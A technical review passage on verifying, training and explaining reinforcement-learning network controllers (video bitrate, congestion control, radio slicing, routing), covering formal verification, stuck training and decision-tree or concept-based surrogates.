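When k-induction is inconclusive or too slow, an invariant can sometimes prove the property instead. An invariant divides all states into two groups so that the system can never move from the first to the second. If every starting state is in the first group and every bad state is in the second, the system can never reach a bad state. No general method can find such divisions automatically, so the user of whiRL 2.0 chooses which inputs or outputs to vary, and the tool then searches for a boundary between the groups.

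Amir and colleagues wanted to know how heavy the loss had to be before Aurora always lowered its rate. The tool finds this threshold by binary search. Suppose the user sets an upper limit of 9 on the sending ratio. The solver first checks whether Aurora can fail to slow down when all ten ratios lie between 5 and 9. If it proves that this can't happen, it tries 3 to 9. If it finds a counterexample there, it tries 4 to 9, and a proof for that range ends the search. The user then knows that Aurora always slows down when all ten ratios lie between 4 and 9, and that it sometimes doesn't when the lower limit is 3.

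Amir and colleagues ran this search on several copies of Aurora they had trained on the same data to similar average rewards. In some copies, failures occurred only when the highest past sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, failures depended on the absolute level of the ratios. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same problem in image classifiers, but with Aurora a solver could locate the difference between copies.

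### Comparing a policy with itself

Most of the properties above describe an extreme situation in which an expert knows the right answer. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, wanted to check requirements over the whole range of conditions a controller might meet. Nobody knows the right bit rate for most states, but an operator may still know how two decisions should relate. For example, if measured throughput rises and nothing else changes, the bit rate should not fall.

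Their tool, diffRL, makes two copies of the policy. One receives a state x, and the other receives the same state after a small change s. The property is

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x and s in the stated ranges,

where π(x) is the chosen action, f measures the unwanted difference between the two actions, and d is a tolerance. For the throughput requirement, s raises only the measured throughput, and f is the resulting drop in the bit rate, π(x) − π(x + s). To test sensitivity to measurement noise, s changes every input by at most ε in either direction, and f is the size of the change in the action, |π(x) − π(x + s)|.

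Solvers have trouble with the final step, in which the controller picks the highest of several outputs, because they don't know in advance which output will win. The tool therefore creates a separate query for every forbidden pair of actions. In the Pensieve experiments, the forbidden pairs were drops of three or more levels when throughput rises:

| Bit rate before the rise | Forbidden bit rates after it |
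|---|---|
| 1850 Kbps | 300 |
| 2850 Kbps | 300, 750 |
| 4300 Kbps | 300, 750, 1200 |

For each of these six pairs, a solver searches for a state in which the first copy picks the higher rate and the second picks the lower one. If it proves that no such state exists for any pair, the property holds throughout the range. Splitting the property this way loses no accuracy, but the property still allows large drops. Pensieve could go from 4300 to 1850 Kbps in response to higher throughput and still satisfy it. Forbidding any drop would take 15 queries.

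Zangooei and colleagues used three solvers, gave each 600 seconds per query, and recorded the result as safe, unsafe or unknown. Only two of the solvers could handle Pensieve's architecture. Running both was worthwhile because, for the larger of two Pensieve networks, only one of the two finished in time on about 60 percent of the queries that either resolved. They also tracked the properties through training and found smaller networks easier to verify.

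The size of the input range affected the results most. When each of Pensieve's inputs could vary over the middle 60 or 80 percent of its range, the solvers decided most queries, but over the full range they left many undecided. For Aurora, all three solvers proved three properties over the middle 70 percent of each input's range. Over the full range, one solver found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time.

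These percentages make the coverage look larger than it is. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so covering 70 percent of each input's range covers only 0.7⁹, or 4 percent, of the space of possible inputs. If all 25 of Pensieve's inputs varied over 60 percent of their ranges, the coverage would be about three in a million. The share of real traffic covered could be much higher, since ordinary conditions may lie near the middle of the ranges. But the coverage excludes every state with an input near either end of its range, such as an almost empty buffer.

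Aurora also draws its actions at random, from a normal distribution whose mean is the neural network's output. For Aurora, diffRL compares the two means and reports a violation if one is at least 0.25, which raises the rate, and the other is at most −0.25, which lowers it. When the means are exactly 0.25 and −0.25, the paper's formula gives a 48 percent chance that each sampled action has the same sign as its mean. The proofs over the middle 70 percent rule out violations, but they don't rule out opposite actions caused by the random draw.

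### The radio controller that jumped from 3 to 29 units

The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among slices. A slice is a group of users with similar requirements, for whom the operator has promised a certain level of service. CMARS reads 19 inputs, including recent breaches of that promise, signal quality and demand from other slices. It scales each to a number between 0 and 1, then chooses how many units of capacity to give the slice.

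In a version with 30 possible allocations, a change of at most 0.001 in the inputs changed the controller's choice from 3 units to 29. On an input that counted up to 1,000 devices, that would be a difference of one device. The network in this example was nearly idle, with little traffic, few active devices and no recent breaches of service. The jump may do little harm at that moment, because hardly anyone else needs the capacity, but it still defeats the controller's purpose of meeting the promises with as few units as possible.

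Another counterexample, in a version with 15 allocations, should worry an operator more. Queues were about half full, many devices were active, and the slice had recently received less service than promised. Changing the inputs by no more than 0.01, the experiments' usual limit, cut the slice's allocation from 9 units to 1.

In both cases, the solver could choose the worst combination of changes across all the inputs, which random noise would rarely produce. A counterexample also doesn't show that its starting state can occur in a real network. Zangooei and colleagues describe some of their counterexamples as corner cases that are probably rare in the training data, and suggest using them for further training. Before training on them, an operator could search their own records for similar states and measure how much service users would lose.

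diffRL checks one decision at a time without a model of the network, so it needs no assumptions about how the network responds. A proof holds for every state in the range, including states with histories that could never occur. But the proof doesn't show that the closed loop is stable. In the tests of the 30-allocation version of CMARS, only jumps of 16 units or more counted as violations, so a controller could swing back and forth by 15 units at every decision and still pass.

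A controller can also pass by ignoring its inputs. If Pensieve always chose 300 Kbps, it would satisfy every property that diffRL checked, because its choice would never change. Zangooei and colleagues therefore recommend these checks only for controllers that already earn good rewards. Eliyahu and colleagues require Pensieve to leave the lowest bit rate on a fast connection. That requirement would expose a controller that always chose 300 Kbps, because it restricts the action itself instead of comparing two actions.

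### Using proofs during training

A counterexample shows the operator that something is wrong, but not how to change the weights. She can retrain the controller, but the new copy may violate the same property. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, addressed this by including a verifier in the training itself. They applied it to Orca, which combines a neural network with the heuristic Cubic. At regular intervals, the neural network adjusts the congestion window that Cubic suggests:

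window = 2²ᵃ × Cubic's window, with a between −1 and 1.

The neural network can thus shrink the window to a quarter of Cubic's suggestion or enlarge it to four times that size.

Yang and colleagues first showed why Orca needed better training. On a synthetic link with changing bandwidth, Orca used most of the capacity. But when they added random errors of up to 5 percent to the queueing delay it observed, Orca kept sending with a small window even when the delay was low, which left much of the link idle. On another synthetic link, Orca failed without any added noise. Cubic computed a window of more than 100 packets to fill the available capacity, but the neural network repeatedly cut it to less than 50, and Orca stayed in this state for a long time.

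Their method, C3, calculates bounds on the neural network's output during training, as the interval pass did for the two-input network above. For a range of delays, for example, it finds the lowest and highest change Orca could make to the window. It then compares this range with the one the property permits and adds the distance between them to the training reward. In the two-input example, the first pass gave a lower bound of −1 where the property required more than −0.6, so the distance could be the shortfall of 0.4. Using a distance means that training can reward each small improvement before the whole property holds, which a plain yes or no would not allow.

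The bounds take little computation but are loose, as in the first pass of the example, so training may penalise Orca for actions it would never take. The resulting proofs cover large parts of the input range, but not all of it.

In the best cases from tests on synthetic and real traces, a C3 controller trained for good performance reduced 95th percentile queueing delay by 78 percent compared with Orca, with similar bandwidth use, and by 84 percent compared with Cubic. Its average bandwidth use was up to 7 percent higher than that of Vegas. A separate C3 controller, trained for robustness, was much less sensitive to noise than Orca.

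The method is now called Canopy. In the EuroSys 2026 version, the verifier also measures how well a finished controller performs on worst-case inputs. In Chen and colleagues' CCLab experiments, measurement errors reduced Canopy's bandwidth use less than Orca's. However, Orca used more bandwidth in random scenarios and slightly more when each controller faced its worst adversarial scenario.

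## Judging whether a controller has been trained well enough

A controller can satisfy every property an operator verifies and still be mediocre, because verification doesn't show how it compares with the policy that better training might have produced. Dethise and colleagues wanted ways to detect a mediocre policy, notice during training that it is stuck, and improve it. All three are hard because training can settle at a local maximum.

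### How training gets stuck

Pensieve's reward formula can create such a trap even on a very simple link. Suppose the link carries a steady 2850 Kbps, and a simplified controller has a single parameter p, the probability of choosing 2850 Kbps for a chunk. Otherwise it chooses 1200 Kbps. Two neighbouring chunks differ with a probability of 2p(1 − p), and every switch costs 1.65. Ignoring stalls, the average reward per chunk is

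1.2(1 − p) + 2.85p − 1.65 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.2 − 1.65p + 3.3p².

| p | Average reward per chunk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.85 |

The best policy is p = 1, but below p = 0.25 the reward rises as p falls. A training run that starts at p = 0.2 therefore moves towards p = 0, and its reward climbs from 1.00 to 1.20. A run that starts at p = 0.3 also begins with a reward of 1.00 but climbs to 2.85. Both reward curves rise and then go flat, so an operator who sees only the lower one has no reason to suspect that the controller earns 58 percent less than it could.

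Pensieve's real policy also takes the last bit rate into account, so it could learn to stay at 2850 Kbps after reaching it. But a run of L chunks at the higher rate adds 1.65L to the reward, and the two switches subtract 3.3, so the run raises the total only if it lasts more than two chunks. A half-trained policy that usually drops back after one chunk will learn to avoid the higher rate altogether. The bonus for randomness in Pensieve's training counteracts this by pushing p towards 0.5. If the bonus fades too early, the policy keeps avoiding the higher rate.

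A training curve can also flatten when the policy is not at a local maximum. *Genet* notes that training is slow if its steps are too small and can overshoot the best policy if they are too large. It also gives an intuitive explanation for poor results over a wide range of conditions. Each update uses only 20 to 50 randomly drawn environments (simulated network scenarios), so successive updates may push the policy in different directions.

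### Seeds, optima, heuristics and held-out conditions

A simple check is to repeat the training with other random seeds. Five Pensieve runs of four hours each would take 20 hours one after another. If the starting values of p in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the runs end at 1.20, and the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 1,000. The operator would almost certainly see at least one better run and know that those ending at 1.20 had fallen short. But if nine out of ten starting points led to 1.20, all five runs would end there 59 percent of the time. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence of a good policy, especially as the runs share the same inputs, traces and network architecture.

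A computed optimum is more informative. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the best sequence of bit rates for each test viewing, given full knowledge of the bandwidth to come. Their method considers every combination of chunk number, previous bit rate and buffer level, with the buffer rounded to a tenth of a second. For 48 chunks, six bit rates and a 60-second buffer, that is about 170,000 situations with six choices in each, or roughly a million calculations per viewing. The table compares this optimum with Pensieve, the heuristic robustMPC and ReSiN, a version of Pensieve that He and Liu trained differently:

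| Controller | Mean reward per chunk | Bit rate (Mbps) | Stalling per chunk (seconds) | Change in bit rate per chunk (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline optimum | 1.105 | 1.142 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| ReSiN | 0.923 | 1.062 | 0.014 | 0.080 |
| Pensieve | 0.866 | 1.044 | 0.012 | 0.126 |
| robustMPC | 0.748 | 1.113 | 0.046 | 0.167 |

Pensieve scores 0.239, or 22 percent, below the optimum. By the QoE formula, lower bit rates account for about 41 percent of this gap, switching for 39 percent and stalls for 20 percent. Part of the gap arises because Pensieve lacks information about the future. ReSiN also lacks it, but scored 0.057 higher than Pensieve with the same inputs and architecture. If that difference is real, better training could have closed about a quarter of the gap.

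The difference is uncertain, though. When He and Liu averaged over all the checkpoints they saved during training, ReSiN's lead shrank to 0.015 (0.891 against 0.876), with 95 percent confidence intervals of nearly ±0.05 on each figure. They used five random seeds for this comparison, but these appear to have varied only the test viewings, and testing one trained policy many times doesn't show how another training run would have turned out.

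For many controllers, computing such an optimum is impractical, so the operator has to compare the controller with heuristics instead. In the table, Pensieve beats robustMPC by 16 percent, so it would pass that comparison even if ReSiN's lead were entirely real. Comparing averages can also hide losses. *Genet* trained three policies with different seeds for each of three tasks (video streaming, congestion control and load balancing). The policies outperformed the heuristics on average, but they did worse in a substantial share of the test environments, and their average advantage shrank as the range of conditions widened. An operator should therefore also count how often the controller does worse than the current heuristic.

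Tests on held-out conditions, which the controller did not meet in training, can reveal that the training conditions were too narrow. The same team trained a congestion controller on the synthetic range that Aurora's designers had used. It was competitive with BBR on new links from that range but did much worse than BBR on recorded cellular and Ethernet connections. Controllers trained on cellular recordings also did worse than BBR on Ethernet, and those trained on Ethernet recordings did worse than BBR on cellular. But held-out tests can easily miss a policy that is stuck. The simplified controller that always picks 1200 Kbps earns 1.20 on any steady 2850 Kbps link, whether or not it trained on that link, so its training and test scores would be identical.

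### Properties that hold at one checkpoint and fail at the next

The reward curve also leaves out changes in behaviour that matter to an operator. Zangooei and colleagues used diffRL to test checkpoints of Pensieve from different stages of training, starting with the untrained network. They looked for large drops in bit rate after a rise in throughput. For the larger of their two networks, later checkpoints had fewer violations and more proofs of safety. A few violations remained at the end of training, and some queries that the solvers had proved safe at one checkpoint became unsafe after further training.

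The larger network had 103,174 parameters and the smaller one 27,142. Their reward curves were nearly identical, but the solvers left about 45 percent fewer queries unresolved for the smaller network. They could establish its behavior in more cases, though this doesn't mean it behaved better. The comparison covers only two networks, but if two networks earn the same reward, an operator has good reason to deploy the one she can check more fully.

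Even with the architecture and input range fixed, the share of queries the solvers left unresolved varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, so size was not the only factor. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that policies from later checkpoints can be harder to verify because the boundaries between their decisions are more complex. Longer training may therefore improve a policy while making its properties harder to prove.

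An operator therefore has to repeat the proofs even after a short round of fine-tuning on a few known failures. This is practical for a network of this size. The three Pensieve properties produce 24 queries for each input range. If two solvers each get up to ten minutes per query, those 24 queries take at most eight hours, even when run one at a time. That would suit an operator who retrains once a week and keeps the previous copy in service until the new one passes, but it would be too slow for a controller that adjusts its weights continuously.

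### Training where a heuristic does better

Canopy guides training with a verifier. *Genet* guides it with a heuristic, on the reasoning that if a simple rule does much better than the learned controller in some conditions, the controller probably has something to learn there. The method starts with a broad range of conditions and repeats three steps:

1. It trains the current policy for ten rounds of updates.
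2. It searches for a configuration in which the policy falls furthest behind the heuristic. A configuration is a set of ranges, such as a bandwidth of 2 to 3 Mbps and a buffer of 5 to 10 seconds.
3. It adds that configuration to the training mix with a weight of 30 percent and scales the old mix down to 70 percent.

The search maximises

Gap(p) = R(heuristic, p) − R(policy, p),

where p is now the configuration and R is the average reward over ten environments drawn from it. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next configuration to try. Within 15 tries, it found configurations almost as good as the best of 100 random ones.

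Training stops after nine additions. By the stated weights, the original range would then make up only 4 percent (0.7⁹) of the mix, although the paper gives about 10 percent. At either share, a policy could forget how to handle conditions it learned early. The researchers report only mild forgetting, and performance got worse when they reserved a minimum share for the original range.

A controller's gap to a heuristic can be a better guide to whether more training will help than its gap to the optimum, because training can't close some of the gap to the optimum. The researchers illustrated this with two sets of bandwidth traces, X and Y. Their video controller was further from the optimum on X, where bandwidth fluctuated often, but training on X barely improved its results there and made them worse on Y. Training on Y, where the heuristic was well ahead of the controller, improved its results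 on both sets.

In new synthetic environments, *Genet* improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 8 to 25 percent for video streaming, 14 to 24 percent for congestion control and 15 percent for load balancing. On held-out traces, the gain was 17 to 18 percent when both methods had access to real traces in training. *Genet* also tested the video and congestion controllers on five real network paths, at least five times each, and the controllers beat the other schemes in all but two cases. In one case, the path was faster than the highest bit rate required, which left no room for improvement. In the other, the congestion controller did worse because the path had a longer queue than any in its training.

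*Genet* can overlook conditions in which its heuristic also performs poorly. If a learned controller shares Cubic's weakness on links with random packet loss, there is no gap between them, so *Genet* may not select those links for training. Using several heuristics would reduce this problem. A large gap also doesn't always mean that more training would help. Aurora waits to collect measurements before each decision, while Cubic and BBR can react to every acknowledgement, so Aurora may fall behind them when bandwidth drops suddenly, however long it trains.

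These results date from 2022 and compare *Genet* with the training methods of that time. According to He and Liu, a 2024 system called Plume selects training conditions for video streaming differently. It groups similar traces and prioritizes some of them so that common conditions don't crowd out rare ones. He and Liu object that Plume still models the network as if its governing rules were fixed, which limits how well it can handle conditions that change.

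### Noticing a stall during training

A neural network can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in general, defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less than it would improve a freshly initialised network. The cause is still unknown, which makes the loss hard to detect directly. Loss of plasticity can flatten the reward curve, but so can a local maximum, where the network could still learn but no small change would raise the reward.

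Two studies by the same researchers tested this on video streaming controllers, both in simulation. *Plasticity-Aware Mixture of Experts for Learning Under QoE Shifts* (He and Liu, 2025) repeatedly changed the weights in the QoE score during training. For news, picture quality counted six times as much as smoothness or avoiding stalls. The high weight went to smoothness for documentaries and to avoiding stalls for live streams. Ordinary networks were slow to adjust. The proposed controller, PA-MoE, divides the work among several small networks and adds random noise to their updates so that they gradually lose what they learned earlier. Its QoE was 45.5 percent higher than that of a similar design without the noise.

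The study tracked two possible warning signs. One was the share of dormant neurons, whose output is close to zero. The other was feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns a layer of the neural network can still represent. PA-MoE had fewer dormant neurons and a higher feature rank than the designs that adapted poorly.

In the work on ReSiN, He and Liu changed the bandwidth instead. They trained a controller on traces averaging above 3 Mbps, switched to traces below 2 Mbps, and then switched back. The controller never regained its earlier performance on the fast traces. An operator could check for this problem without looking inside the controller, by testing whether it gets back to its old score when familiar conditions return.

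ReSiN is meant to prevent the decline by resetting neurons that contribute little. It resets a neuron only if the neuron's output is at most half the average for its layer and the controller's output is barely sensitive to the neuron's incoming weights. Under the bandwidth switches, ReSiN's typical score over all of training was 0.504, compared with 0.181 for ordinary training. He and Liu acknowledge that they exaggerated the switches, and each result comes from only two training seeds. On ordinary traces, the improvement was the small, uncertain 0.015 mentioned earlier.

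The ordinary traces also cast doubt on dormant neurons as an alarm:

| Training method | Dormant neurons | Mean reward per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pensieve | 16.9% | 0.876 |
| Reset by low output only | 5.8% | 0.877 |
| Reset by low sensitivity only | 14.8% | 0.854 |
| ReSiN (both conditions) | 8.1% | 0.891 |

Resetting neurons based on their output alone removed about two thirds of the dormant ones but left the reward almost unchanged. ReSiN had more dormant neurons than this method but a slightly higher reward. An operator who set an alarm on the share of dormant neurons would therefore risk discarding a sound controller or keeping one that had stopped improving.

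The definition in *AltNet* suggests a more direct test. When the reward curve flattens, the operator can train a fresh network on current conditions, give the old one the same amount of further training, and compare the two on held-out traces. If the fresh network clearly performs better, the old one had stalled, either at a local maximum or because it lost plasticity. The operator can replace it without knowing which. If the two perform equally well, both may still be stuck at the same poor local maximum.

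## Explaining a controller or replacing it with readable rules

An operator who finds that her controller violates a property or has stopped improving still has to work out what to change. She can fit a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates the controller. She can then read the surrogate to learn what rule the controller seems to follow, or deploy it in place of the neural network.

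### Fitting a tree to a policy

The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the buffer below 10 seconds?" Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which names an action. To build a tree, a program records the controller's actions in many states and repeatedly picks the question that best separates states with different actions. Unlike a LIME explanation, a tree has to cover the whole policy.

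A tree fitted only to the controller's own sessions can go wrong when it makes the decisions itself, because one choice that differs from the controller's may lead to a state for which the tree has no examples. Meng and colleagues designed Metis to correct for this. When the tree strays from the controller's path, the controller's neural network takes over, and Metis adds the resulting states and actions to the tree's training data. Metis then refits the tree and repeats the process until the tree stays close to the controller's path.

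Metis also favours states in which a mistake would be costly. It picks state s for the training data with a probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected return if the controller continues as usual from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first. Metis picks states in proportion to V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the return lost by taking the worst available action. Suppose V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) are 20 and −5 when the buffer is almost empty, and 40 and 38 when it is comfortably full. The differences are 25 and 2, so Metis picks the first state 12.5 times as often as the second. Picking states this way improved the tree's QoE on 73 percent of traces, with a median gain of 1.5 percent over all traces.

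Pensieve's tree can have up to 1,000 leaves, but when Meng and colleagues pruned it to 200, its average QoE was still within 0.6 percent of Pensieve's. The tree's top two levels test the last bit rate, which was also the highest-ranked input in the 2019 study with LIME. The team therefore redesigned Pensieve's neural network to connect the last bit rate directly to the output layer. The new network could represent the same policies as the old one, but its average QoE after training was 5.1 percent higher, which suggests that the original design had made a good policy harder to find.

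A tree also copies the controller's faults. On a steady 3000 Kbps link, the best bitrate was 2850 Kbps throughout, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise switched between 1850 and 4300 Kbps. The tree did the same. On a 1300 Kbps link, Pensieve's QoE was 0.983 and the tree's was 0.986, while a buffer-based heuristic scored 1.050.

Meng and colleagues corrected part of this fault without retraining the neural network, by raising the share of each missing bit rate in the tree's training data to about 1 percent. The new tree beat Pensieve by about 1 percent on average, and by 4 percent at the 75th percentile on the 3G traces.

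### Finding the critical choices in a routing plan

A routing controller plans paths across a whole network, which is hard to express as a tree. For such controllers, Metis instead looks for the choices on which the plan depends most. It lists every pair of a path and a link on that path, and gives each pair a weight W between 0 and 1. A low weight weakens that pair in the controller's input. Metis then finds the weights that minimise

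D(Y_W, Y_I) + λ₁ ΣW + λ₂ H(W).

D measures how much the controller's output changes when its input is weakened. The second term keeps the total weight small. H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all 0.5, so the third term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A pair should therefore keep a high weight only if weakening it would change the plan.

The researchers tested this on a version of RouteNet, a learned routing controller. About 10 percent of the pairs had weights above 0.8. On the path from node 6 to node 9, the first hop to node 7 had a weight of 0.886 because the alternatives were longer. The total weight on each link correlated with the link's traffic at 0.81. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights are reasonable, but the correlation also means that a simple traffic count would account for about two thirds of the variation in the totals.

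The weights help an operator choose how to move a flow off its path. If two detours leave the original path at different nodes, she can choose the one that stops using the link with the lower weight. Of 750 comparisons, 72 percent followed this rule, and another 19 percent came close. A random choice would be right about half the time, so the weights are a useful hint, but she should still measure the delay after moving the flow.

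### Using trees to expose shortcuts

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, presented Trustee, which builds decision trees for any kind of model. They designed it to check whether security models, such as those that classify traffic as malicious or benign, succeed for the wrong reasons. For example, if all the attacks in a training set came from one computer, a model could take what researchers call a shortcut and score perfectly by recognising that computer.

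Trustee builds its tree in five steps:

1. It takes a random sample of the training data, labels it with the model's own outputs, and fits a tree to part of it.
2. It tests the tree on the rest of the sample and adds the examples the tree got wrong, with the model's answers, to the data.
3. It repeats these steps and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, the share of decisions on which the tree and the model agree. (For classifiers, Trustee uses a related score called F1.)
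4. It prunes this tree to the k branches that handle the most examples.
5. It repeats the whole procedure and picks the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step makes it less likely that the final tree reflects chance differences in sampling. Trustee then produces a report for a human expert. If a few inputs are enough to classify almost all the data, the expert should suspect a shortcut, although the task may simply be easy.

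Willinger and colleagues, some of whom developed Trustee, used it to examine more than half a dozen frequently cited networking models. They found shortcuts, reliance on accidental correlations, and failures on unfamiliar data. One such problem is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that finding none does not show that it can be trusted. In 2023 the team knew of no case in which a Trustee tree had taught networking experts a new strategy.

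Trustee is less useful for finding the conditions in which a controller fails because it prunes rarely used branches. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these branches often reflect overfitting and can be ignored when explaining a model's most important decisions. That is reasonable when looking for a shortcut that affects most of the data, but a controller's worst failures may occur in the rare conditions that those branches handle.

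### Explaining decisions with concepts

Even a pruned tree can be hard to read. Trustee's tree for Gelato, a learned ABR controller on the streaming platform Puffer, has 195 decision nodes before pruning and 61 after. To explain why Gelato chose a low bit rate in one state, an operator has to follow seven questions about the buffer, chunk size and picture quality at different times.

*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that explains a controller's decisions with phrases such as "extreme network degradation". The tool first uses a large language model (LLM) to draw up a list of concepts from a survey of the field, and the operator can edit this list. The final lists had 16 concepts for video streaming, 8 for congestion control and 10 for detecting denial-of-service attacks.

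The LLM then describes each recorded state in words. A text-embedding model turns these descriptions and the concepts into vectors, and Agua rates the similarity of each pair as low, medium or high. A small neural network δ learns to predict the ratings from h(x), the controller's internal representation of state x. Finally, Agua fits a linear formula that predicts the controller's output y from the ratings:

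y = Wᵀδ(h(x)) + b

The weights in W show how much each concept contributes to a decision. The LLM only prepares the training data and is not used to explain decisions.

In the Gelato example, the operator wonders why the bit rate is low even though the buffer is recovering. Agua attributes the low bit rate mainly to extreme network degradation. The recorded inputs support this, since the time to send a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three before falling to two.

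Patel and colleagues also used Agua to debug Aurora, whose throughput fluctuated on a stable network. Agua showed that Aurora kept responding to "rapidly increasing latency", and the researchers concluded that it had too little information about past delays. They added average latency to its inputs, extended its history from 10 to 15 steps, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more randomness in training. The new controller's throughput stayed close to the link's capacity. But they made all the changes together, so the result does not show which one helped or whether the diagnosis was right.

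The researchers also studied distribution shift by comparing the Puffer data Gelato had trained on, from April and May 2021, with data from June 2024. A plot of throughput showed that conditions had changed. They then tagged each trace with its three main concepts and found more volatile throughput and rapidly emptying buffers in the newer data, but less extreme degradation. When they retrained Gelato on the kinds of traces that had become more common, it reached a higher QoE than a copy retrained on all the new data. The copy had not caught up after more than 10 million steps.

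This supports retraining on selected traces, but it doesn't show that the operator needs concepts to select them. A simple measure of how much throughput varies might have worked just as well. The tags also depend partly on Gelato's actions, because a controller that chooses large chunks empties the buffer faster.

### What high fidelity leaves unknown

Patel and colleagues compared the fidelity of Agua and Trustee on test data that neither had seen in training. Agua's results varied slightly with the LLM:

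| Model explained | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video streaming) | 94.6% | 94.9% | 98.2–98.3% |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 21.5% | 23.5% | 93.2–93.6% |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 99.1% | 97.7% | 99.6–100% |

The comparison's design favours Agua, because Trustee has to predict decisions from the raw inputs, while Agua starts from the internal representation that the controller uses to compute its output. δ also rates each concept with three probabilities, so the linear formula receives 24 numbers for Aurora's eight concepts. These numbers may contain information about the state that has little to do with the concepts' names. An operator could check this by fitting Agua again with irrelevant concepts. If fidelity stayed high, then high fidelity with the original concepts would not be evidence that they were the right ones.

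Even a correct fidelity figure can hide important errors. On the 6,816 decisions that Dethise and colleagues recorded for Pensieve, a surrogate with 93 percent fidelity would disagree with the controller about 477 times, and one with 99 percent fidelity about 68 times. If the disagreements were independent, the first surrogate would match the controller throughout a 48-chunk video only 3 percent of the time, and the second 62 percent of the time. But the disagreements may instead cluster in rare conditions. If Pensieve behaved dangerously in 1 percent of its decisions, a surrogate could be wrong about every one of them and still have 99 percent fidelity.

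Low fidelity can also be harmless. Metis's tree for Pensieve matched only 84.3 percent of its decisions, which would mean about 1,070 disagreements in the same 6,816, yet its average QoE was almost the same. Choosing a slightly different bit rate has little effect when the buffer is well filled, but may cause a stall when it is nearly empty. An operator should therefore measure fidelity separately for low-buffer states and for any failure scenarios found by a search. Patel and colleagues themselves noted in their 2024 workshop paper that fidelity does not measure how useful an explanation is.

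A concept list may also omit something the controller relies on. *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, 2026) proposes a way to measure how complete a list is. It treats each internal representation as a point in space and each concept as a direction in that space. Completeness is the share of the points' total variance that lies within the space the concepts span. If the points have variances of 6, 3 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, and the concepts cover only the first and last, completeness is 7/10, or 70 percent.

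Agua's lists scored 13.3 percent for video streaming, 8.7 percent for congestion control and 12.7 percent for attack detection. Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the size of the representations, which have 3,096 dimensions. They therefore also tried keeping only the directions with the most variance. Their second score is the largest share of the variance they can keep while the concepts still cover essentially all of it. It was about 76 percent for congestion control, which they call substantial, and roughly 58 and 63 percent for the other two, which they call moderate. (The paper's text and figure disagree about which of the two scored higher.)

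The second score is a poor measure of the concepts' quality. Any two arrows in a plane cover the whole plane unless they lie along the same line, whatever they represent. Likewise, eight concept vectors will normally cover any eight-dimensional space. By the paper's definition, the congestion-control score is therefore roughly the share of variance in the eight largest directions, and eight random vectors should score about the same.

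It is also unclear whether the scores describe the controllers. The version of Aurora that Eliyahu and colleagues verified had only 48 neurons, so a representation with 3,096 dimensions probably comes from the text embeddings of the LLM's descriptions rather than from the controller. Niedermayer and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature with little variance may still be critical to a decision. A signal that is on in 1 percent of states has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of one that is on in half of them, even if it triggers the controller's worst mistakes.

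Even an explanation with high fidelity and completeness needs to be tested by experiment. For example, if Agua's explanation for Aurora's fluctuations is rapidly increasing latency, the operator can hold the latency inputs steady and check whether the fluctuations stop.

### Deploying the tree itself

If the operator deploys the tree instead of the neural network, the tree's rules show exactly what the controller will do in any state. The tree's disagreements with the network then matter only if they reduce performance.

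Trees also run faster than the neural networks they replace. Pensieve's tree added 0.06 seconds to page load time, compared with nearly 10 seconds for the neural network. Meng and colleagues also converted AuTO, a learned scheduler for data-centre traffic that took 62 milliseconds per decision, by which time many short transfers have finished. The tree was about 27 times faster, which let it schedule 33 percent more transfers on one set of traces. On a programmable network card, it took 9.37 microseconds per decision. NVIDIA has also built a tree-based controller.

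A tree's properties are easier to prove than a neural network's, because each leaf covers a simple range of values for every input. To prove that the bit rate never falls when the latest throughput rises, a program checks that raising that input alone can't move a state from one leaf to another with a lower bit rate. With 200 leaves there are 39,800 ordered pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. For Pensieve's neural network, solvers left many queries of this kind undecided.

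An operator can follow one path through a 200-leaf tree, but she will struggle to keep all 200 rules in mind, and AuTO's trees have 2,000 leaves each. This kind of tree also can't faithfully represent a policy with internal memory. Meng and colleagues found it difficult to match the neural network's performance by training a tree from scratch, so the operator still needs the network to train the tree. They leave open how well the trees generalise to new conditions.

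### Rules written by language models

An LLM can also write the rule as ordinary code, without training a neural policy. The best-known system for this is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data-centre scheduling among AlphaEvolve's uses.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. An engineer supplies instructions, an initial program, and an evaluator that scores new versions. An LLM proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results. It keeps only the top-ranked correct programs to build on, while preserving some variety in properties such as length and complexity. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed, so the approach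 is available outside Google.

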